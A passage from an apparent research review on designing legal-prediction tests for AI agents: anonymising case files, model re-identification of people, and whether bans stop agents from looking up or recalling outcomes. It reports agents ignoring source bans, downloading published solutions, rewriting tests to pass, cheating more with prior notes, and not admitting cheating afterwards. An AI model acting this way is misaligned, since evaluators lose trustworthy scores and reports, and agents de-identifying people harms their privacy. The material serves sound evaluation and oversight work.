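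Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders*, prepared paragraphs from New Jersey appeal briefs and official directives for publication. They told a language model to extract the names of parties, judges, lawyers and witnesses, as well as docket numbers, addresses and company names that could identify a party. They also told it to leave names within case citations, such as "Smith" in "Smith v. Jones", and abbreviations for statutes, such as "N.J.S.A."

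The model replaced 147,044 details in 96,032 paragraphs. Stammbach and colleagues checked 50 paragraphs by hand. The model had left 25 of these unchanged, and they found nothing in them that it should have removed. In the other 25, 67% of the removals were correct, 5% were legal terms, and 28% went too far, taking out the names of judges or of organisations that didn't identify a party. The instructions had listed judges among the names to extract, so some of these "errors" reflect uncertainty about what to remove rather than a failure to follow instructions.

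The rule about citations would need an exception for Halloran, because the appeal briefs cite the trial court's ruling, *Halloran Bakery v. Northmere Mutual*. A model that left every citation unchanged would leave the parties' names in the file. The evaluator has to replace the names in citations to the present dispute but no others.

A party may also appear in a precedent. Suppose the leading case on late notice is *Northmere Mutual v. Ortiz*. If the evaluator changes it to "Company 2 v. Ortiz", the agent can't easily find the precedent and can see that both cases involve the same insurer. If the name stays, it is a possible clue to the insurer's identity, though a weak one, because large insurers are involved in many cases.

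Identifying details are easier to remove from short statements of law than from case files. For *CaseFacts*, a model wrote claims about legal principles from summaries of US Supreme Court cases, with instructions to leave out party names and dates. Only 154 of the 6,294 claims still contained a name that mattered.

The researchers then checked whether the 154 claims with names were easier. GPT-4o had to judge each claim and name the cases that settled it. Without search, its combined score for a correct verdict backed by the right cases was 0.222 on those claims and 0.185 on the test set. The researchers saw no meaningful difference and kept the claims.

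Names may explain the higher score, but the two groups contained different claims, and those with names may have been easier. A better test would use the same claims with and without names. Even then, the result would be weak evidence about Halloran, because a general claim about late notice would mention neither the tank nor the 47 days.

### What remains without the names

Direct identifiers make up a small part of what can identify someone in a judgment. According to *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators*, 4.4% of the words that annotators marked in the European judgments belonged to direct identifiers, such as names and application numbers, 63% belonged to indirect identifiers, and the annotators judged that the rest could stay in the text. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* explains that most of the identifying details are in the introduction and the statement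 of facts. An evaluator would usually give the agent these parts and withhold the court's reasoning.

Courts that anonymise their judgments often leave identifying details in place. Dutch courts replace the names of individual litigants with terms such as "plaintiff", but *Open Data, Privacy, and Fair Information Principles* (2025) points out that readers may still recognise people from the facts, and that the lawyers' names remain.

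After the evaluator removes "Halloran Bakery", "Northmere Mutual" and the docket number, the file could still contain:

- the bakery, the rooftop tank and the owner's stay in hospital
- the 30-day deadline, the 47 days and the $412,600
- the state, the trial court, the judge and the dates of the trial ruling and oral argument
- the lawyers' names, if the evaluator removed only the parties
- sentences quoted from the policy or the trial ruling
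- the particular combination of precedents that the two sides cite.

Each fact on its own may fit many cases. Suppose a database holds 20,000 appeals about late insurance claims. One in 200 involves a bakery, one in 100 a collapsed water tank and one in 20 an owner in hospital. If these features are independent, the expected number of cases with all three is

20,000 × 1/200 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 0.05

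so a case that has all three is very likely to be the only one. The numbers are invented, but they show why a few ordinary facts can do the work of a name. The evaluator can't remove all of these facts, because the bakery's argument depends on the owner's illness.

### Early tests on court judgments

Nyffenegger and colleagues tested whether models could name the people in 7,673 anonymised rulings that the Swiss Federal Supreme Court issued in 2019. Only the court knew the real names, so the court helped check the guesses. Two small models trained on legal text identified one person, and the other models identified nobody.

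This result provides little evidence about large models, because Nyffenegger and colleagues gave GPT-4 only 50 of the rulings, and it answered that the person was not named in the text instead of guessing. They suggest that its privacy training may explain these answers.

GPT-4 was much better at identifying people it was likely to have read about. Given Wikipedia biographies with the subject's name masked, it included at least part of the right name in its five guesses 71% of the time. Rewording the biographies gave little protection. The average score of five open models fell only from 0.35 to 0.33, so the models evidently didn't depend on remembering exact sentences.

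News coverage also helped GPT-4 identify people in court rulings. Nyffenegger and colleagues linked seven Swiss rulings to press reports by hand. When given passages from those reports, GPT-4 named five of the seven people, though it gave the full name only once. The researchers concluded that the risk of identification was small at the time but would probably grow as models became larger and gained access to search.

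*Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025) measured how much the risk of re-identification depends on what else a model can read. Models tried to restore the masked details in 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, using different collections of background documents. *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025) later tested a small reasoning model on the same judgments. The table shows the share of masked details that each model restored exactly.

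| Model | No background documents | Summaries, reports and articles | Original judgments as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, trained for the task | 0.8% | 11.3% | 66.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 0.9% | 10.6% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3 4B with reasoning | Not tested | 15.3% | 57.2% |

Removing names offers much less protection if the search tool can return the original judgment, which contains the outcome. For example, if a date filter fails to exclude the Halloran opinion, the agent can recognize the dispute from the rooftop tank and the notice given after 47 days, even without the bakery's name.

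Without background documents, the models restored less than 1% of the details, even though the judgments are public and may have been in their training data. But these were small models, and restoring a masked date exactly is harder than recognising a case. In a related test, a program had to pick the applicant from a list of 127 names. With the details still masked, the right name was in its top ten for 28.3% of the judgments, compared with 7.9% for random choice.

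### Search agents and anonymised interviews

More recent models are much better at identifying people, at least those with a public profile. *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) used 822 synthetic interviews about using AI at work. GPT-5.4-mini wrote each one from public facts about a real person who had answered questions on Reddit. Wen and Li removed personal names and checked for other direct identifiers, then asked 15 model configurations (models with particular settings, such as more reasoning effort or no search) to name the person. They could mark every answer because they knew who each interview was based on.

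The five best configurations could search and identified 47% to 48% of the people. Without search, three open models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash) identified 15% to 28% from memory. GPT-4.1 Mini, an older model, identified 2.8%.

Wen and Li then compared several protections on 143 interviews. They chose only interviews in which at least one of 12 configurations had identified the person, so the percentages are much higher than they would be for the full set.

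| Protection | Characters changed | Average share identified |
|---|---|---|
| No further protection | – | 75.1% |
| Software masks the remaining organisations, places and other names | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Paraphrasing passages that a model judged identifying | 0.91% | 48.4% |
| Deleting those passages | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |
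| Instructing the model not to identify the person | None | 21.6% |

After software masking, at least one configuration still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. Many people were identified from ordinary phrases, such as a description of someone's job combined with a project and a time period. Name-finding software isn't designed to remove such phrases. In Halloran, it would mask "Northmere Mutual" but probably leave "rooftop water tank".

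False details gave much better protection against recognition, but some models still named the right person. These models noticed that the false details contradicted the rest of the interview and treated them as transcription errors. False details can also spoil a legal test. If the evaluator changed the 47 days to 25, the bakery would have met its deadline and the appeal would make no sense.

In their comparison of protections, Wen and Li tested only one model without search, GPT-4.1 Mini. Masking cut its accuracy from 11.2% to 5.6%. They left out the three open models without search, which would have been most useful for judging parametric leakage. The results therefore can't show how well masking works against a strong model's memory.

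### A model can withhold a name it has found

Telling the models not to identify the person lowered average accuracy more than any change to the text, but the effect varied widely between models. Accuracy fell to 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and for GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting. Gemini 3.7 Flash still identified 50.3% of the people, and Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy rose from 42.7% to 47.6%.

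A model that obeyed by withholding a name may still have seen it. Among runs where the model withheld the name, the search results had included it in 37%, and the answer still described the person in some detail, such as an occupation or employer, in 58%. Gemini 3.1 Pro retrieved the name in 62% of the interviews despite scoring 0%.

Withholding the name protects privacy somewhat because the reader doesn't learn it directly. But in a legal test, an agent that finds the Halloran opinion has still seen who won, even if it never mentions the bakery. An evaluator who checks only whether the final answer names the case would miss this, so they would also need to check the agent's search record.

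### How interviews differ from judgments

The recognition rate from the interviews can't be applied directly to court cases. The subjects had chosen to publicise their lives and work, and the interviews drew on web pages that an agent could also find. Wen and Li warn against treating the figures as an estimate for people in general. Many litigants have little online presence, and a routine appeal may have no press coverage, which should make recognition harder.

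Other differences make recognition easier. The synthetic interviews were not on the web, whereas a court usually publishes its judgment with the facts and the result in one document, so the Halloran agent could match several details of its case file to a single page. It would also have a good reason to search for those details, since a lawyer looking for precedents would try terms such as "hospital" and "late notice".

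Wen and Li told the models to identify the person. A legal agent has a different task, but it may still work out who the person is. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that agents sometimes linked anonymous records to real people without being asked, though they did so more often when asked. With very sparse data from a well-known set of anonymised Netflix film ratings, agents recovered 79.2% of identities, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method.

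An agent can also identify the parties without knowing the outcome. For example, it might work out that the insured is Halloran Bakery but find only a news story about the flood. Another agent might recall that a court excused late notice after a tank collapse, without remembering any names. Asking that agent to name the parties would not reveal that it knows the result.

### What the agent loses

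Anonymising a text can lower a model's performance even when the model has no memory of the outcome. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, using transcripts of calls in which companies discuss their results with investors. GPT-4o-mini read each transcript and estimated the risk that the company's credit rating would fall within a year. The calls took place after the model's knowledge cutoff, so if the model did better with the original text, memory of the later downgrade is unlikely to be the reason.

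The researchers anonymised the transcripts in two ways. In one, name-finding software replaced companies, people, dates, numbers and other details with labels. In the other, a language model masked the text and checked whether it could still identify the company or date. If it could, it paraphrased and masked the text again.

| Version of the transcript | Company still identifiable | Rise in downgrade risk when the model's score rises by one standard deviation |
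|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 6.1 percentage points |
| Software labels | 66.9% | 4.7 percentage points |
| Repeated rewriting by a language model | 9.0% | 4.9 percentage points |

A larger number in the last column means the model's score better separated risky companies from safe ones. Both methods weakened the prediction by a similar amount, but the software left about two-thirds of the companies identifiable. An evaluator who uses simple software may therefore lose useful information without gaining much protection. Careful rewriting seems a better choice, although these results come from company calls, not case files.

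Wu and colleagues restored one category of detail at a time to find out which mattered. Restoring numbers and dates, or the names of people and companies, recovered much more of the original signal than restoring places. Names can matter because readers use them to interpret other facts. In Wu and colleagues' example, dismissing 10,000 employees may be a sign of trouble at a failing retailer but of careful cost control at a profitable technology company.

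The model also quoted the passage behind each of ten risk assessments. About 41% of the lost predictive power arose because anonymising had removed a reason or led the model to a different passage. The other 59% arose because the model cited the same passage but rated its risk differently. Checking that the important sentences are still in the file is therefore not enough, because the model may rate them differently without their context.

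The method of removal also affects performance. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on long, multi-step reasoning problems. It scored 0.73 on the original text, 0.70 when each name had its own consistent label, 0.58 when names were replaced with general terms (so every city had the same label), and 0.52 when names were deleted. Telling the model that the text was anonymised made no clear difference.

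Replacing numbers with labels can destroy their meaning, even when the labels are consistent. In one economics question, the euro rose from $1.36 to $1.40. When Deußer and colleagues replaced the two prices with numbered labels, the model concluded that the euro had fallen. Similarly, if the Halloran file said that the policy required notice within "Number 1" days and the owner gave it after "Number 2" days, the agent could not tell whether the notice was late.

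Results varied greatly between tasks. On a test of answering questions from retrieved documents, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32 when consistent labels replaced names. On a test of common misconceptions, most of the five models improved, perhaps because names had been prompting false associations. The two strongest models lost the most on average, but all five are now old, so current models may lose less.

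Removing identifying details lowers performance very little on some legal tasks. Stammbach and colleagues compared eight search models on briefs with and without the parties' details. The share of relevant paragraphs that appeared among the first five results never changed by more than about one percentage point. Public defenders had written the queries about legal questions, such as the difference between reasonable suspicion and probable cause, and the parties' names had little bearing on the answers. In Demir's tests, invented names lowered scores for choosing a legal holding by only a few points. Predicting who wins an appeal depends much more on the details of the dispute, so removing them could lower performance more.

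### Details that identify a case and affect its result

Five kinds of detail cause particular difficulty because they help to identify a case and can also change the legal answer:

| Detail | How it helps to identify the case | Why the agent may need it | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Limits the search to one court's decisions | Determines which precedents are binding | Keep the state and level of court; remove the district or division |
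| Judge | Narrows the list further, especially with a date | May be real evidence about the likely result | Remove the name unless the task concerns that judge |
| Date | Can be matched to a list of decisions | Determines which law applies and whether someone met a deadline | Keep the reference date; turn other dates into intervals where possible |
| Place | Connects the case to local news | Often determines which state's law applies | Keep the state; remove the town |
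| Party's public role | May fit only one person at a given time | Can change the legal test | Describe the role in more general terms |

Some details both identify a party and affect how the law applies, so the evaluator can't always remove the identifying part and keep the legal part. In the United States, a public official who sues for defamation over official conduct has to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. A private person usually has to prove less. If the evaluator changes "the governor" to "the claimant", the agent may apply the wrong test. But anyone can work out who the claimant is if the file keeps the word "governor", the state and the year. Using "a senior elected official" instead preserves the legal point and makes the person somewhat harder to identify.

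Dates need similar care. Moving every event in Halloran forward by five years would preserve the 47 days but might put the dispute under a different insurance statute. Leaving out the year would hide the date but make it harder to know which law to apply. Writing "day 0" for the collapse and "day 47" for the notice keeps the interval, and the agent can use a separate reference date to determine which law was in force.

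Whether to remove judges' names depends on what the test is for. The moot-court agents had to imitate particular Supreme Court justices, so they needed the names. In Halloran, the names of the three appeal judges might help an agent predict the result from their voting records. An evaluator testing reasoning from statutes and precedents could remove them, but one seeking the best possible forecast should keep them.

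Rounding sums of money can hide facts that matter to the dispute. Replacing $412,600 with "about $400,000" would make an exact search less useful, but if Northmere's policy covered losses only up to $410,000, it would also hide the fact that the sum exceeded the limit. The evaluator therefore has to check each change against the legal issues, preferably with a lawyer's help.

For Halloran, a reasonable file might keep the state, the reference date, the 30-day deadline and the 47 days, and call the parties "the insured business" and "the insurer". If nobody disputes that the policy covers the damage, "a rooftop water tank" could become "a plumbing failure". The owner's hospital stay would have to remain because the appeal depends on whether it excuses the delay, but it is also one of the details most likely to help a model recognise the case.

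## Does telling the agent not to cheat work?

Telling an agent not to cheat usually reduces cheating but doesn't reliably prevent it. A ban on looking up the decision works almost perfectly with some agents and badly with others, though the evaluator can find many violations in the agent's logs. A ban on using memory is harder to enforce because nobody can observe whether a model is using it. In the main experiment, telling models to ignore everything after a certain date removed only about half of the advantage they had on questions whose answers they could have learned in training. Most of the evidence comes from forecasting, coding and web research, not law. The instruction is still worth including because it is easy to add and makes clear what counts as a violation.

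### Three different instructions

"Do not cheat" can mean three things, which evaluators often run together. In the Halloran test, the separate instructions might read:

| Instruction | Possible wording | What the evaluator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Do not search for the decision | "Do not look for or open any ruling in this appeal." | Search queries, opened pages and commands |
| Do not use memory of it | "Do not rely on anything you remember about how this dispute ended." | Only indirect signs, such as unusually good scores |
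| Say so if you recognise the case | "If you recognise this dispute, say so in your answer." | What the agent reports, but not what it leaves out |

Unlike a search, the use of memory leaves no record. If the model gives the bakery an 80% chance, the figure may reflect the older late-notice cases, a half-remembered newsletter about the ruling, or both, and the model can't reliably tell how much each contributed.

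An agent can also see the ruling without breaking the ban on searching for it. For example, a search for precedents on late notice might return the opinion of 14 March. The agent then has to ignore what it has read, and checking whether it did is as hard as checking whether it ignored a memory. The instruction should therefore cover this case, for example by requiring the agent to stop and report it.

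### When agents ignore a ban on looking something up

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of a ban on looking up the answer, in *Wiki Live Challenge*. They asked research agents to write encyclopedia articles on 100 subjects and compared the results with recent Wikipedia articles, which served as the answer key, much as the court's opinion does in a legal test. The prompts prohibited the agents from using Wikipedia. When an agent asked a follow-up question, the reply included "Always exclude the search or reading of Wikipedia pages."

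The researchers then measured the share of each agent's statements that cited the forbidden article. It was 33.8% for Perplexity's agent, 23.4% for Google's agent based on Gemini 3 Pro, 14.7% for Google's agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 4.7% for Qwen's. For the other five systems it was 1.1% or less, including zero for Doubao and Grok.

These figures probably understate how often agents broke the rule, because an agent that read the article but cited the article's own sources would appear to have obeyed. One system with a low rate, based on GPT-4.1, gave few citations of any kind. On legal tasks, agents obeyed micro1's ban on web research more often, and seven of eight models never broke it. However, the files in those matters already supplied the law the agents needed.

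Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated computer system within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model it checked tried to cheat at least sometimes, and that searching the internet for solutions was a common method. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. That rate covers every kind of cheating, so it doesn't measure how often a legal agent would look up a ruling.

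More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than less capable ones in these tests. AISI suggests that the details of a model's training matter more than its capability. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a newer agent will obey a ban just because an older one did.

Logs can reveal violations that don't show in the final answer. In 2025, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, used a language model to search the records of its past tests and had people confirm the successful cases of cheating. On 40 hacking challenges, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had used a solution published online and one in which o3 had. On 498 software repairs, o3 twice read a later version of the code that already contained the fix.

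The software repairs resemble decided disputes because the solutions have already been published. CAISI had left internet access on so that agents could install the software they needed, and the agents used ordinary commands to download the answers. A log of search queries alone would not have shown these downloads, so the evaluator of a legal agent should also record every command the agent runs and every page it opens.

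### Pretending not to know

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether a model told to ignore what it knows behaves like a model that really doesn't know. They gave nine models yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Their paper gives the total as 477 in one place and 470 in another, but the two groups of questions add up to 477:

- 201 questions had resolved before the earliest knowledge cutoff of the nine models, so every model could have learned the answers.
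- 276 questions had resolved after the latest cutoff, so none of the models should have known the answers.

The models answered with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, and in each case both directly and after reasoning step by step, which made four conditions. Each model answered each question three times per condition, and the researchers averaged its forecasts. All the questions resolved after the date in the instruction.

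If the instruction worked and the two groups were equally difficult, the models should have done equally well on both. Li and colleagues therefore measured

gap = average Brier score on later questions − average Brier score on earlier questions

A positive gap means the models did better on the questions whose answers they could have learned. When they answered directly, the instruction reduced the gap by 48%.

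The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions, leaving a gap of 0.010, but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, leaving 0.111. Li and colleagues suggest that models find it harder to ignore events that received a lot of news coverage. If so, the instruction would work less well for Dobbs than for Hargress's disability appeal, but this experiment had no separate category for court cases.

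Closing 48% of the gap doesn't mean that the models ignored 48% of the results, because a model may remember a result and merely sound less certain. For example, a model might give the bakery a 60% chance without the memory, but 70% when it remembers the win. The 70% forecast still looks cautious, but its squared error is 44% lower. The instruction could also make a model discard evidence it was allowed to use, which would worsen its scores and close part of the gap without removing any leak.

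### Reasoning models and clean explanations

Step-by-step reasoning did not make the instruction work better. The table shows the gap that remained with the instruction in place.

| Models | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Three reasoning models | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Six other models | 0.064 | 0.067 |

The reasoning models had larger gaps than the other models, even though their explanations referred to later information slightly less often. With step-by-step reasoning under the instruction, 98.8% of their explanations contained no such reference, compared with 98.2% for the other models. Li and colleagues conclude that training models to reason may teach them to build acceptable arguments for answers they have already memorized.

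That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The reasoning models may have memorized more results, in which case a larger gap would not mean they are worse at ignoring them. The comparison also included only three reasoning models, and the other group contained OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which also reason before answering.

Two of the forecasts show why explanations are hard to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023, and its explanation cited the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' ratification of the application. This clearly broke the rule, since those votes took place after the cutoff in the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024. Its explanation was that such ceasefires are rare, and it gave 10% to 20% as a rough starting point. The lower final figure could reflect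 sound judgement or a remembered result, and the explanation doesn't show which.

### Were the later questions simply harder?

Li and colleagues checked in three ways whether the later questions were harder for everyone, and the results make it unlikely that difficulty explains most of the gap.

Li and colleagues first compared the two groups of questions using forecasts that people on Metaculus had made in the first two weeks after each question opened. The human Brier score was 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, a difference of 0.011. They contrast this with a gap of 0.13 for the models. That figure appears to be the gap without the instruction, because the direct-answer gaps in the table above average about 0.07 across the nine models, which is still more than six times the human difference.

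They then gave two models the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September 2024, should not have known the answers and scored 0.204 (lower is better). DeepSeek-V3.2, with a later cutoff, could have known them and scored 0.136. On questions whose answers neither model could have known, DeepSeek scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21, so DeepSeek was not the better forecaster in general. Some of DeepSeek's advantage on the late-2024 questions may have come from background news of that period, but the instruction prohibited using that too.

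Finally, the researchers plotted each model's scores by quarter. GPT-5.1's Brier score rose by about 0.13 at its cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek's rose by about 0.17 at its cutoff in January 2025. If the questions had gradually become harder, both models should have got worse at the same time.

The cutoffs are uncertain. Li and colleagues date DeepSeek's to December 2024 in one table and January 2025 in another. One example also seems to be in the wrong group. It asked about a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon by 1 January 2025, and they treat the answer as unknown to Gemini 2.5 Pro. But that model's stated cutoff is January 2025, and its explanation cited a report from 25 November 2024. Putting such questions in the later group would tend to make the gap look smaller, so such mistakes are unlikely to have created it.

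### When later knowledge affects an answer indirectly

A model finds it easier to withhold a later fact than to work out what it would have believed without that fact. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested three kinds of question on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B:

| Kind of question | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that changed | Who is US president, as of 2022? (Biden, not Trump) | 82.5% |
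| A word that gained a new meaning | What does "TikTok" mean, as of about 2010? (the sound of a clock, not the video app) | 70.0% |
| A consequence of a later event | When will the Tokyo Olympics take place, as of 2018? (2020, not 2021) | 19.2% |

One version of the instructions told the model that its memory ended on a certain date and that it must assume it had never learned any later facts, "even if they seem obvious or intuitive to you now". A second version prohibited even reasoning about later events. Neither version was consistently better.

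In the Olympics example, the model has to leave the pandemic out of its reasoning even though the question doesn't mention it. Predicting an appeal from an anonymised file could pose a similar problem. A model asked how the court ruled in Halloran can tell that the instruction covers the answer, but a model that reads only about an insured business and an owner in hospital may use what it learned from the ruling without recognising that the file describes the same case. Removing names could therefore make the instruction harder to follow, although no one seems to have tested anonymisation and the instruction together.

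Reasoning models did much better on the questions about consequences. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% of them and OpenAI's o3 on 48% to 53%, compared with 13% to 20% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. This doesn't necessarily contradict Li and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Gao and colleagues counted a success on these questions when the instruction changed the model's answer. A model can choose 2020 even when it has learned that the Games took place in 2021. For a forecast, the evaluator needs to know whether the memorized outcome still affects the probability.

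### Making the model recall the date and the facts

*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) improved on these instructions by adding two short steps before the answer. The model first restates its cutoff, then recalls relevant facts from before that date, with their years. In Halloran, it might write that its knowledge ends in February 2024, then that a court in the same state excused late notice in 2016.

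The table gives the share of correct answers to questions about the consequences of later events. This measure is stricter than one that counts any changed answer.

| Model | Basic instruction | With step-by-step reasoning | With cutoff restated | With cutoff restated and facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 53.2% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 64.6% | 66.4% |
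| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 68.4% | 70.2% |

General step-by-step reasoning lowered all three scores, and GPT-4o's fell by half. Asai and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning leads a model to bring up related events from after the cutoff. The new steps helped less with direct factual questions, where gpt-oss-120b did slightly worse with both steps than with the basic instruction.

Success rates also depend heavily on the questions. With the same basic instruction and the original measure, GPT-4o succeeded on 56.7% of these questions but only 14.4% of those in the earlier study. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff, which may explain part of the difference. An evaluator shouldn't expect either figure to hold for court cases.

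In a second test, Llama 3.3 had to say whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. The correct answer under the instruction was always "no". The model got 72.0% right with the basic instruction and 89.5% with both recall steps. The basic instruction worked worst when the cutoff was closest to the event (67.3%, compared with 74.9% at nine years). With both steps, accuracy was not lower at close cutoffs. Accuracy at close cutoffs could matter in law, where the reference date may be only weeks before the ruling.

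However, a model could do well on this test by answering "no" to everything. The test doesn't include events from before the cutoff, so it can't show whether the recall steps also make the model deny things it should know. A legal agent that ignored the Halloran ruling but also discarded the older late-notice cases would be a poor subject for a test of legal reasoning. The recall steps are worth trying, but nobody has yet shown that they make forecasts of past events match forecasts made without knowing the outcome.

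### When an instruction has no visible effect

If an instruction doesn't change the scores, there may have been no leak, or the agent may have ignored the instruction. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *ADRA-Bank*, which gave research agents questions based on published academic papers. The agents had to find the paper behind each question or, for review articles, the works the article cited. Because later publications might reveal the answers, the researchers compared unrestricted runs with runs whose prompt set a date limit.

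Adding the date limit barely changed average retrieval accuracy, which rose from 25.18% to 25.27% for OpenAI's agent and from 36.77% to 37.15% for Google's. Guo and colleagues infer that leakage was negligible, but they don't report checking whether the agents stopped using later material.

Suppose an agent obeys the limit in a share c of its runs, and later material adds L points to its score. The instruction should then lower the average score by about

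c × L

The result is zero if there is no useful later material (L = 0) or if the agent never obeys (c = 0). The evaluator can't tell which from the score alone, and needs to look at the publication dates of the pages the agent opened in runs with and without the limit.

With the date limit, the accuracy of the OpenAI agent's reports fell by 4.1 points on questions based on research papers but rose by 3.0 points on those based on reviews, so the average changed little. The agent found the right research paper exactly half the time in both conditions, compared with 62% in the main results, which suggests that the test used only part of the benchmark. With a small sample, the test could easily have missed a modest leak.

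### How the wording changes the amount of cheating

The same ban can have very different effects depending on what else the prompt asks for. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested this in *ImpossibleBench*, using programming tasks in which a program must pass a set of automatic tests. They changed the tests to contradict the written description of the task. A model could then pass only by violating the description, so every pass counted as cheating.

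On one set of 103 tasks, the researchers compared four prompts that all prohibited changing the tests. The loosest also told the model to pass all the tests, while the strictest told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to force the program to pass. From the loosest prompt to the strictest, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1%, and o3's fell from more than 85% to 33%.

Wording helped much less on a set of longer tasks from real software projects. A strict prompt lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Legal research also takes many steps and uses several tools, so these smaller effects are probably a better guide for legal evaluators.

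On the longer tasks, letting the model end the task by asking for a person to intervene made a bigger difference. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero for the models tested, though they also completed fewer of the ordinary tasks.

An evaluator could apply the same ideas to Halloran. A prompt that asks the agent to "predict the correct result" but forbids it to find the ruling gives it conflicting aims. It would be better to ask for an honest estimate based on the law and evidence available on 1 March 2024, and to say that an uncertain answer is acceptable. The prompt could also let the agent stop and report if it comes across the ruling.

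The cheating rates themselves don't apply to law. The programming models got feedback when their work failed and could try again, whereas a legal agent usually gets no sign that its forecast is wrong. The lack of feedback may reduce cheating, but probably not by much. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, allowing repeated attempts with feedback raised the average cheating rate on the longer tasks only from 33% to 38%.

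An agent's notes from earlier work can also weaken a ban on cheating. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) repeated the longer programming test with newer models and kept the prompt against cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 29% of the tasks. That rose to 74% when it had notes it had written during earlier jobs, in which updating an outdated test had been the right thing to do. Such notes barely affected Claude Fable 5.

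A legal agent could easily bring a similar habit to a test. Checking whether a higher court has reversed a ruling is good practice, and an agent that keeps notes between sessions may have written itself a note to always do so. In the Halloran test, following that note would reveal the answer. The evaluator should therefore start each test without notes from earlier work, even if those notes contain nothing about the case.

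### Asking the agent to report what it recognises

Telling the agent to report when it recognizes a case is useful if it does so, but the lack of a report is only weak evidence that the case was unfamiliar. When AISI asked models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited, the models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described these attempts as wrong less than half the time. In some cases, a model admitted the action but said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may have been a genuine misunderstanding.

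An agent may find it harder to report recognising a case than to report a prohibited search. If it searched for the Halloran ruling, it has a record of the search, but if it vaguely recalls how a late-notice case ended, it may not identify that case as this one. It may also mistake an unfamiliar case for one it recalls, so an evaluator who drops every case an agent claims to recognise will drop some unfamiliar ones too.

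Asking the agent at the start whether it recognizes the case could also encourage it to search its memory before it makes a forecast. The evaluator can avoid this by asking afterwards, but should still tell the agent from the start to report any ruling it finds during its research. Such reports are easier to check because the evaluator can compare them with the log.

### Why keep the instruction?

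The instruction takes only a few sentences, and there is little sign that it harms ordinary performance. Zhong and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between their four prompts on the original versions of the shorter programming tasks. A ban on memory might do more harm in law if it led the agent to discard older precedents, so the prompt should state that the agent may use any law from before the reference date. The prompt also shouldn't name the case if the evaluator has removed the parties' names from the file.

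The instruction also defines what counts as a violation. Without it, an agent that looks up the Halloran ruling has done what a careful lawyer would do with any dispute, and its developer could reasonably object to a penalty. A clear ban makes the search a violation whatever the agent's reasons. This benefit is limited to actions the evaluator can see, so adding "do not use your memory" doesn't help in the same way, because the evaluator usually can't show that the agent broke the rule.

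The evaluator should decide before the test how to treat runs that break the rule. Dropping them could make an agent look better than it is if it tends to look for the ruling in difficult cases, since the cases left to score would be easier. It is fairer to report how often each agent broke the rule and repeat those cases with the ruling blocked.

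## How can evaluators tell whether an outcome leaked?

Evaluators can detect some leaks, but no check proves that an outcome stayed hidden. They can ask the model what it remembers, search the agent's log for the ruling, check the dates of the claims behind its forecast, or compare its scores on seen and unseen cases. Comparing scores can detect memory that the agent never mentions, but it takes hundreds of cases and gives only an average. In a test on 100 US Supreme Court cases, removing leaked claims from the agent's reasoning hardly changed its scores. But the model still saw the case names, so the test doesn't show that memory matters little in law.

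### Asking the model what it remembers

In a recognition probe, the evaluator separately asks the model to name the case or its result from the test input. For Halloran, the evaluator could show the model the anonymised file and ask which case it describes. They could also give only the parties' names and ask who won the appeal. Each question should come in a fresh session after the forecast, so that it can't influence the forecast, and with search turned off, so that the answer comes from the model's weights.

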